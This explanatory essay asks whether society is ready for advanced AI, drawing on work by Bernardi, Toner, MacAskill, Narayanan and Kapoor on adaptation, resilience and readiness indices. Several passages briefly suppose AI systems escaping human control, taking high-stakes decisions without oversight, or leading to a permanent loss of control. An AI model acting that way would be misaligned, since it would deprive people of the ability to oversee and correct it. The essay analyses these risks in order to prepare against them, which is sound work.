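# Is the World Ready for Advanced AI, and What Must Its Developers Do to Prepare Society?

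## What does it mean for the world to be ready for advanced AI?

Society is ready for advanced AI to the extent that its institutions and people can limit the harms and gain the benefits of AI systems that approach or exceed human ability across many kinds of intellectual work. Readiness involves governments, employers, hospitals, network defenders and the general public. It also involves frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, because their decisions largely determine what everyone else has to prepare for and how much time they have.

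Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), resigned in October 2024. In a post about his departure, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that "the world is also not ready". Meyer's 2024 Fortune report, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes his team's job as thinking about policies that would help both the company and society prepare. OpenAI disbanded the team as he left.

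Brundage immediately qualified the statement. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute it, and he distinguished it from the question of whether the company and the world were on track to be ready at the relevant time. A hospital due to open in March doesn't need to be ready for patients in January, but it must be finished before they arrive. The date by which the world must be ready for advanced AI is uncertain and may come earlier than expected, so two people can agree that the world is unready today and disagree completely about how alarming that is. A country may also handle today's models quite well while falling further behind in preparing for the next ones. Brundage only hinted at whether the world was on track, saying the remaining gaps were big enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. He has stayed in the field so far, and Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*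 page lists him as founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

His verdict was an insider's judgement, and he gave no measurements to support it. He was also about to start work as a policy advocate, which gave him some incentive to stress urgency. But people who stayed in the industry have since written much the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems have the maturity to wield the power that AI will bring. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), was concerned that no one is prepared. None of these statements includes a test that the world could pass or fail, and devising one requires a more exact idea of what preparing consists of.

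### How a capability turns into harm

The most useful vocabulary comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which traces harm from AI along a causal chain with five stages. Developers build a capability (development). It spreads to many users and other developers (diffusion). Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or not (use). That use leads to a first harmful event (initial harm), and further damage follows (impact).

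Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a particular employee a trustworthy-looking message to try to get into the employer's systems. At the development link, a company trains a general-purpose model that can write fluent, personal messages. At diffusion, the company offers the model to the public, and a cybercriminal signs up. At use, the criminal has the model write messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs only if a message works and the criminal reaches sensitive files; a message caught by a spam filter is a harmful use without an initial harm. At impact, the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

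People can try to break this chain at any link. Before development, the company could train the model to refuse such requests, or make its output easy to recognise as machine-written. Before diffusion, it could release the model to a small group first, keep it behind an online interface with filters, and cut off customers who break the rules. Bernardi and colleagues call these measures capability-modifying interventions, because they change what the AI can do or who can have it. Adaptation is everything that reduces harm later in the chain without changing the capability or its spread.

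Adaptation comes in three kinds. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer could keep its employees' names and contact details away from strangers, and the state could threaten phishers with prison. The prison sentence comes long after the crime, but the threat counts as avoidance because it is meant to deter people beforehand. Defence aims to make the phishing messages fail once they arrive. The manufacturer could train its staff, install software that flags suspect emails, and restrict the most sensitive files to a very few people who need a colleague's approval to open them. Remedy aims to limit the harm after a successful break-in. The company could plant false documents among the real ones, and the government could make it less tempting for engineers to work for the foreign buyer, because stolen plans are often of little use without the engineers'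 know-how.

Bernardi and colleagues give the chain in words, but a little arithmetic makes its logic plainer. Let *N* be the number of harmful uses in a year, *p* the chance that any one of them succeeds, and *L* the average loss when it does. Then

expected loss = *N* × *p* × *L*

Avoidance lowers the number of attempts (*N*), defence lowers their success rate (*p*), and remedy lowers the loss from each success (*L*). In an invented example, 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate and a loss of $100,000 per success produce an expected loss of $2 million. If society halves all three numbers, the expected loss falls to $250,000. If a cheaper model then spreads and attempts rise tenfold, it climbs to $2.5 million, which is more than before society adapted. The three numbers are not really independent, because real attackers change their methods when defences improve. Still, the same precautions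 can be ample at one level of diffusion and far too weak at the next.

Bernardi and colleagues want developers to try to stop harm at its source, and present adaptation as a complement. They compare it with climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also adjust to the warming that happens anyway (27% of climate finance goes on adjusting, by an OECD estimate they quote). But they doubt that controlling the AI itself will be enough, partly because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took at least $4.6 million of computing; two years later the firm Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, on another estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 took. Policing a fixed level of capability would therefore mean policing ever smaller actors,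 perhaps one day private citizens. Filters can also block legitimate uses, since one that keeps virology from a would-be bioterrorist may keep it from a medical student too.

Open-weight models make the difficulty worse. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how they behave. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A developer's restrictions on a new model may therefore give society less than a year to prepare before anyone can download something similar.

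The chain also covers harm that nobody intends. In another of Bernardi and colleagues' examples, companies, ministries and armies hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each because the system seems more efficient than the person it replaces. The initial harm is that high-stakes decisions go ahead without effective human oversight, and the impact ranges from bad decisions to a permanent loss of control over society. They propose that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical posts, much as competition authorities break up harmful business arrangements. This remedy looks much weaker than the ones for phishing, because it works only if people still have enough power to apply it.

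Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as an aid to finding possible measures and do not claim that any particular measure would work well. A government could not determine from it alone how much staff training to pay for.

### Adapting once and being able to keep adapting

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting as threats change, which takes more than a single adaptation such as training a company's staff to spot one kind of fraudulent email. They describe a cycle in which society identifies and forecasts risks, develops and compares possible responses, puts the chosen ones in place, and measures whether they help, then returns to the risks that remain. For the arms manufacturer, this might mean learning from a developer's pre-release tests that a new model writes unusually convincing messages, choosing between more training and tighter limits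 on file access, and then counting how many employees still click on links in fraudulent emails.

Each part of the cycle can fail separately. Good forecasts depend partly on information that only developers have before a release, such as how much computing power a training run will use or how a model performs on tests for dangerous abilities. Evaluating responses takes trials and money. People may also know what to do and still not do it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI leaves less time than that, and its role in a given harm is often harder to trace than the role of smoking.

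So a country can have either readiness or resilience without the other. It might be ready for one capability by luck, because it already has the right defences, but have no way of noticing the next. Or it might run the whole cycle competently and still be unprepared for a capability that arrives too soon.

Other researchers use "resilience" more broadly. Gandhi and colleagues' *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a method for scoring how well a society could handle AI risks, shows a tension within the idea between coping, which means preserving an existing system under stress, and adaptation, which can mean replacing it. A university could call itself resilient because it copes with AI-written coursework by having students write their essays in a supervised hall, or because it adapts by rethinking what its degrees should test.

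The term "resilience" also raises a political worry. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) fear that it could become an empty buzzword. Technology companies have used it to publicize their philanthropy and to argue against regulation, and talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable while leaving the people it affects to do the adjusting. The worry is fair, but it does not invalidate the concept. Bernardi and colleagues hold the capability fixed to isolate what adaptation achieves, which does not settle whether a developer should have released the capability or who should pay for the adjustment.

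Interest in societal resilience has grown because a rising number of incidents have shown that prevention is not enough. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues gave resilience its own place in their 2026 research agenda, beside risk assessment, development and control.

### Safe systems, competent developers and a society that can cope

Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean, roughly, ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. This definition covers so much that people who agree "we are not ready" may be thinking of different failings. It helps to ask separately whether the AI is safe, whether its developer is competent to manage it, and whether society can absorb it.

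An AI system's safety depends on whether it does what people intend, including in situations unlike its training, and whether anyone can check. Alignment is researchers' term for the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling up its models at maximum speed for much longer.

To be competent as an organisation, a developer has to protect its models from theft, leave enough time for testing and act on bad results. Brundage thought AI companies do not necessarily give safety and security the attention they deserve by default, partly because their interests differ from society's and partly because outsiders find it hard to verify their promises. Meyer cites sources who said that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. Developers now increasingly use AI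 to oversee their other AI, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the people in charge may then struggle to understand their own oversight system.

Society's ability to absorb AI belongs to the later links of the chain, from use onwards, and it can fail even when the earlier links hold. If a company tests carefully, guards its secrets and builds a model that follows its instructions faithfully, employers could still use that model to replace workers faster than any welfare system could respond. The failure can also start with the developer, since a well-behaved model does little good if a careless company lets someone steal it and remove its safeguards.

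The three questions affect one another, since every mistake by a developer adds to what society has to cope with. Resilience can also only partly make up for an unsafe system. After a phishing attack, the government, police and courts still work and can deal with the damage. A lasting loss of control to AI systems might leave nobody able to attempt a remedy, so most of the protection against such dangers has to come from the AI itself and its developers.

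### Ready for which capability, when and where?

Simons and colleagues observe that resilience is always resilience to something, and readiness is likewise always readiness for something. "AGI" is a poor name for what the world needs to be ready for. Brundage, who helped draw up OpenAI's five-step scale of AI capability, called it an overloaded phrase that suggests a more binary way of thinking than makes sense, according to Futurism's *The world is also not ready*. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, notes that AI abilities are so uneven that different definitions of AGI may come true at very different times. The arrival of AGI also can't serve as a deadline for readiness, because experts disagree about whether it has already happened. Serious people said that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

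Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion rather than sudden breakthroughs (summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The claim about diffusion is plausible for jobs and public services, because firms and ministries take time to reorganise. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a capability can do damage if it reaches one competent criminal, even before it spreads through the whole economy.

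A country's readiness for advanced AI depends as much on local conditions as on what AI can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use may spare a country some harms, such as heavy dependence on chatbots, but it also means forgoing benefits, and it doesn't protect the country from an attacker abroad who uses AI.

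Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors, could leave less time to prepare. If it speeds up research, the time between one level of capability and the next shrinks, and a government plan that was on schedule when it was written may be late by the time it is funded. The Singapore paper says the acceleration might one day reach a pace that societies cannot manage.

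A yes or no answer to "is the world ready?" is not very informative. It is more useful to ask whether a particular country's hospitals could keep treating patients if, by next summer, anyone could download a model that finds software flaws as well as today's best model. An official could find out the answer and act on it before then.

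## Can society adapt after AI is released, or must it prepare first?

People mostly adapt to a new technology after it arrives. They use it, find out what goes wrong, and then change their habits, their products and eventually their laws. Researchers who expect AI to advance very quickly tend to think this won't be good enough, and that governments and companies must prepare for some capabilities before anyone releases them. Their critics reply that nobody knows enough to prepare for the right things, and that restrictions based on bad guesses could leave society weaker.

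### The argument for preparing first

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI capabilities arrive faster than institutions respond to them.
2. Some of the harms that these capabilities make possible are irreversible.
3. Some preparations take longer than the warning that society will get.

So society should start preparing for those harms before the capabilities arrive.

The conclusion applies only to harms for which all three premises hold. If a harm is irreversible but the defence takes a week to install, a week's notice is enough. If the defence takes ten years but the harm is easy to repair, society can tolerate the harm for a while and learn from it. The argument also assumes that someone knows in advance which preparations will help. People who make the argument often leave this fourth premise unstated, though much of the serious disagreement is about it.

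### Do capabilities outrun institutions?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei supports the first premise by comparing the pace of AI with that of legislation. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while the US Congress can take several years to act on a single subject. He grants that legislators are often slow for good reason, since governments have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. But he worries that even the new willingness to act is at least a year behind the technology.

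The comparison is a little unfair, because legislation is about the slowest thing a government does. A regulator can issue guidance in weeks, and a bank can patch its software in days. A more worrying possibility is that AI speeds up everything else institutions have to respond to. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the decade after 1925. In this compressed history, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War takes about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit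 would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

The danger comes from events speeding up more than people's thinking does. If everything sped up tenfold, including people's thinking, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven case to a century that runs at its normal speed while people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

They think something like this is likely because the amount of AI available for research is growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because running costs were falling tenfold while the available computing power grew 2.5-fold. This has little effect while AI contributes little to research. But if AI's research effort one day equals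 that of humans, the same trends would make the combined effort about thirteen times as large a year later (from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1.04 + 25 ≈ 26).

Thirteen times the research effort may produce less than thirteen times the progress, because drug trials and particle physics experiments take time however many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in such fields than in mathematics or computer science. The trends might also end before AI catches up with human researchers. The tenfold figure is therefore uncertain, but the first premise can hold without it, because a legislature that needs several years to pass a law already struggles with a technology that changes every few months.

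### Which problems can wait for better AI?

If AI will soon be very capable, perhaps people should concentrate on making it safe and leave the other problems for it to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument in some cases. They think searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later, because it will probably arrive late in any acceleration of technological progress.

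The shortcut fails when the problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to take complete control of a country. More capable AI would come later, but the group would control that too, so it would not restore the old balance of power.

The clearest examples of irreversible harm are a permanent seizure of power and a permanent loss of control to AI systems, because either would take away society's ability to correct the mistake. A death in a car crash is irreversible for the victim, but society can still learn from it and fit seat belts. An engineered pandemic falls somewhere in between. Governments would probably survive it, but nobody would accept millions of deaths as a way to learn. Most of the harms that people discuss, such as cheating in exams, bad automated decisions and even many job losses, are more like the car crash,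 so the list of harms that society could not correct afterward is fairly short.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the chance to address a problem can pass long before the problem arrives. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and superhuman AI might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives stay in office for years, so whoever is in charge when a rapid acceleration begins may still be in charge when it ends.

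Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superhuman AI first. The United States and China could each promise now that, if it is first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of such enormous benefits is worth more to most governments than a 20% chance of all of them, because the first fifth meets far more of a country's needs than the last. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. But the winner could break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible would be very hard.

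In 2025, British and American civil servants who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models available to everyone else. If procurement and security rules stay as they are, ministries might be unable to use AI that gives good advice, even if it is developed in time.

### The adaptation buffer

For deliberate misuse, the third premise depends on how long society has between learning of a capability and facing criminals who have it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its becoming cheap and widely available an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, defenders can see what is coming while few attackers have the capability.

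Toner developed the idea as an alternative to permanently keeping dangerous models out of circulation, which she thinks would be oppressive and futile. She compares the falling cost of any given AI capability to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She would rather use the time to help power companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses, though she says she is no expert and offers these only as a sketch.

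She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay wide availability, or they can forecast dangerous capabilities sooner. A small formula keeps the two apart:

exposed period = max(0, *A* − *N* − *L*)

*A* is the time the adaptation takes, *N* is the notice society gets before the first release, and *L* is the lag between that release and wide availability. The "max" keeps the exposed period from falling below zero if defenders finish early.

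This table gives invented figures, in months, for a group of hospitals that must replace outdated software before attackers get a new kind of hacking tool.

| Situation | *A* | *N* | *L* | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| The developer gives six more months' notice | 24 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Wide availability comes six months later | 24 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Emergency funding halves the hospitals' work | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

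A month gained in *A*, *N* or *L* is worth the same, but different people control each number. Hospitals and their funders largely determine *A*, and the first developer determines much of *N*. *L* may depend on whether a rival company in another country publishes an open-weight model.

The real lags are short. The Singapore Consensus put the lag for open-weight models at 3 to 12 months. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) puts the gap between the frontier and what the public can use at a few months at most, partly because developers sell access to their models so widely. If the hospitals still need 24 months to prepare and get 3 months' notice, a 12-month lag leaves them exposed for 9 months and a 3-month lag leaves them exposed for 18. With no notice, they would have only the lag itself in which to prepare.

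The formula is too optimistic in some ways. It assumes that hospitals start work on the day they get notice, so a six-month delay in starting would add six months of exposure. It also assumes that attackers can do no harm until a capability is widespread, although a foreign intelligence service might steal the model in the first week. And it measures time rather than damage. A half-finished defence may stop most attacks, while a single very bad month could matter more than a mild year.

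Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no lag. She is not optimistic about society's chances if several threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also doesn't expect the approach to work as well against AI systems that escape human control. That danger could begin while a developer is using a model inside the company, before releasing it, and a lag after release would then not help.

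Advance notice also helps only if people act on it. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

### The case for adapting afterwards

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so.

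"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes what a model can do from what people do with it. Someone has to turn a capability into a product, and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they did much for American productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign whole buildings and retrain their workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of real cases. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in warning doctors early. Hospitals that have been through something like this will be careful about the next tool. Even ordinary use was limited. By August 2024, 40% of American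 adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI spreads this slowly, institutions have time to adjust as they go.

They also claim that people learn to cope with a technology largely by using it. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably contributed to a plunge in share prices, regulators introduced automatic trading halts. Defences against phishing improved over decades of real attacks. Keeping capable models from the public would deprive defenders of this kind of practice and leave society relying on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone at once.

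Some research on workers also suggests that people adapt to AI more by using it than by training in advance. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents. Agents with two months' experience and an AI assistant did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. General resilience training did much less. Across 37 studies of workplace programmes, the average benefit was about a quarter of a standard deviation soon after training and only 0.07 by later follow-ups. Training people years before they meet a technology may therefore be largely wasted. But people don't learn everything they need through use. In another experiment the paper describes, physicians read chest X-rays less accurately when they received wrong advice, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

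The third part of the case is that AI catastrophes can't be forecast reliably. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident because millions have happened. There are no past AI catastrophes to count and no reliable model of how one would unfold, so published probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor think it wrong to restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates, because reasonable people can reject the premises. In a later guide to the essay, they argued that policymakers must react nimbly to effects they can't foresee, and warned against "the false comfort of prediction". Their objection is to laws that anticipate catastrophe. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, points out that it doesn't apply to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

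MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparing despite uncertainty. Much of the preparation they want would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary, and, like home insurance, it has to be arranged before the disaster starts. This argument works well for expertise, stockpiles and better software, but badly for a licensing system that keeps useful models off the market, because society loses the benefits of those models whether or not the catastrophe would have happened.

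There is little disagreement about measures that impose only a light burden. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend setting up early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection before any disaster, as part of resilience. They mainly oppose heavily burdensome restrictions based on forecasts.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect very rapid progress, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals may have been slow to buy approved prediction tools, but one survey it cites found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. That figure gives little indication of how much the doctors relied on it. It still weakens the idea that institutional caution gives society time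 to adapt, because when staff bring in a technology on their own, it reaches patients before the hospital has written any rules for it.

### How their predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, so we can compare those predictions with what had happened by late 2026.

Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy had held up reasonably well by the middle of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, noted that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. They took this as agreement with their thesis that AI will affect work slowly, but these figures support it less strongly than they seem to. The AI Futures forecasters expect the most important early adoption to happen inside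 AI companies, so a calm labour market in 2026 is only weak evidence against their forecast. Overall unemployment can also stay low while employers stop hiring beginners.

The evidence from software is less favorable to their argument. In 2025 they described AI's effect on real software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest. A year later, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Adoption is easiest at these companies because they have expert staff, little regulation and work that a computer can often check. But fast adoption also matters most there, because the companies' work includes building the next model.

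Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI that finds software flaws to favour defenders. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how good models had become at finding such flaws, they wrote that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They also clarified that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisational adoption, which is a large exception to their argument.

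They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions are hard to score. They admitted that it was unclear how much allowance to make for ordinary human weaknesses such as impatience. In the persuasion tests they discussed, participants stood to lose at most a £20 bonus, so the results are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into something dangerous.

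Their own writing has shifted too. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance from recursive self-improvement. The original essay had judged a gradual increase in automated AI research more likely than a sudden jump. The AI Futures forecasters had already replied that their model has no jumps either, only a curve that becomes extremely steep. A steep enough curve would be as hard for institutions to handle as a jump, so the framework's condition ought to be about speed.

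Slow adoption helps only if someone uses the time to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor have also become gloomier about whether institutions are doing their part. In earlier slides for the World Bank, Narayanan described readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". In 2026 he and Kapoor called the US government's efforts on resilience underwhelming. That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change" and that resilience is the most neglected defence.

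### The Collingridge dilemma

Both sides face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Amodei's account of his own company, Anthropic, shows a problem with preparing first. He writes that Anthropic was clear in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He now thinks laws written then could easily have missed the most important dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. He writes that when requirements are fixed in a list, items that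 hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Statutes are also harder to change than a company's own policy. So Anthropic supported laws in 2025 that required developers to disclose their safety tests, and Amodei didn't call for binding standards until 2026. Waiting also suited Anthropic because it would have had to obey the stricter laws, but that doesn't make him wrong about the risk of early laws targeting the wrong dangers.

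The dilemma is just as much a problem for people who would rather adapt after release. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a case where regulators have acted slowly, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm the platforms cause. Open-weight models are an extreme case of the problem because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Both sides can find support in the history of the car. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, and it kept a version of this rule until 1896. This early rule did nothing about the crashes that later killed millions of people. Waiting also went badly. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but Congress did not give the federal government the power to set safety standards for cars until 1966. Narayanan and Kapoor note that for decades people did not regard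 safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

The slow response to smoking was a different kind of failure. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950, but England did not ban smoking in enclosed workplaces until 2007. The delay came largely from addiction and from an industry that fought the evidence, so better forecasts would not have closed the gap. In the buffer formula, politics can make *A* far longer than any engineering problem would.

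Society did eventually adapt to both cigarettes and cars, but only after terrible harm. It could adapt because the hazards changed slowly. A cigarette in 1980 did much the same damage as one in 1950, and no car could kill a million people at once. Advanced AI may not allow such a long series of corrections, at least for the short list of irreversible harms.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. Applied to AI, this counts against publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities that nobody has had time to defend against. It also counts against an open-ended licensing system, because governments rarely give up such powers. It favours measures that a government can drop if they prove useless, and rules that take effect only when some agreed event occurs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one such event could be AI automating half the work of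 machine-learning researchers. A legislature could debate now what should happen at that point, while the answer is still fairly easy to change, but it would need the AI companies to tell it when that point had been reached.

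## How ready are governments and the public?

No government has an agreed test of whether its country could withstand the harms advanced AI might cause. Several organisations rank countries by "AI readiness", but these rankings mostly measure how well a country could use AI. Far fewer researchers have tried to measure how well a country could cope with AI-enabled attacks or failures.

### What the readiness indices measure

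The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, launched in 2024, scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Rich countries score much higher than poor ones. Good infrastructure and skilled workers would also help in an emergency, but the index does not measure vaccine stockpiles or the security of hospital computers.

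The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, covers more countries. The 2025 edition, still the latest on the publisher's website in late October 2026, scores 195 governments from 0 to 100. It uses 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, the guiding question has changed from how prepared a government is to use AI in public services to how far it can harness AI to benefit the public.

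Two of the six groups relate to harm. Nasha Niva's *Worst in Europe*, a report on Belarus's poor result, explains that governance covers the oversight that keeps AI use responsible and safe. The Lebanese bank Credit Libanais summarizes resilience as a government's ability to manage the social, economic and environmental challenges of moving to widespread AI use. That definition is about a country's own adoption of AI, so it fits job losses better than an attack from abroad.

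An overall score can also hide a weakness that would matter a great deal in a crisis. Suppose one country scores 90 on five groups and 30 on resilience, while another scores 75 on all six. With equal weights, the first country averages 80 and ranks above the second, though the second would probably fare better in an attack.

Real scores have the same problem, since countries with almost the same total can differ in resilience. The Philippines came 49th with 57.76 points, well above the world average of 41.40 reported by BusinessWorld, but it did badly on resilience and infrastructure, according to Cruz (2025) in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*. Egypt came 51st with 57.5 points, yet it led the Arab countries on resilience, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*.

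Egypt also scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, as did Serbia, Australia and the United Kingdom. Policy capacity is meant to measure a state's ability to influence how AI develops and is used within its borders. All four governments are unlikely to have as much of this ability as any state could have, so the indicators are probably just easy to satisfy. Egypt's climb of 14 places since 2024 is also difficult to interpret because Oxford Insights changed its method between the two editions.

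### Measuring how well a society would cope

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* starts from the harms a society might face. Gandhi and colleagues' prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and sorts its indicators into three groups. Vulnerability means background conditions that leave a society open to harm, such as poverty, poor health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a society can use immediately after an attack, including emergency services, stocks of medicine and people who can restore a hacked network. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

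Some facts that count in a country's favor in the readiness indices can also make it more vulnerable. Widespread internet access is part of the digital infrastructure a country needs to use AI, but Gandhi and colleagues list it as a vulnerability because a society that banks online has more to lose in a cyberattack. Australia's internet penetration rate of 97.1% therefore makes it readier to adopt AI but also, other things equal, more vulnerable.

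The groups overlap somewhat. A hospital's everyday capacity counts towards vulnerability and its emergency capacity towards coping, but the same beds and nurses may provide both. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but decided that this would be more precise but too difficult to apply.

They tried the framework on one country, Australia, and did not calculate an overall score. They had no defined ideal and no matching figures for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings, in which a country can place high without scoring high. Australia came second in the world in the part of the Global Health Security Index that covers research that could be misused, but its mark was only 50%, and it had no rule requiring companies to screen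 synthetic DNA orders before sale.

In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in its top tier of countries for cybersecurity. The same year, Australia's own signals intelligence agency found that only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices. Both results can be correct, because a government can have model policies that most of its offices don't follow. But the 15% figure is a much better guide to whether a ministry could withstand an attack.

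Other entries also rest on thin data. Gandhi and colleagues had no good count of cybersecurity professionals, so they substituted the number of Australian developers (1.8 million) on GitHub, a code-sharing site. One index ranks Australia's health system fifth in the world for capacity, but the country has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Another entry in their table is a B-minus that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave Australia's planning, measured against a NATO standard.

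Drills can expose weaknesses that aren't apparent in a written plan. In a small survey that Gandhi and colleagues cite, only two of six hospitals in Queensland had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the previous year. Accidents sometimes expose weaknesses too. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the American security firm CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and broadcasters, and cost more than A$1 billion. The failure, which was not caused by AI, showed how much of the country depended on one foreign supplier. An exercise for an AI emergency could reveal that kind of dependence beforehand, as well as simpler gaps, such as nobody in the responsible ministry knowing whom to call at the company that made the model.

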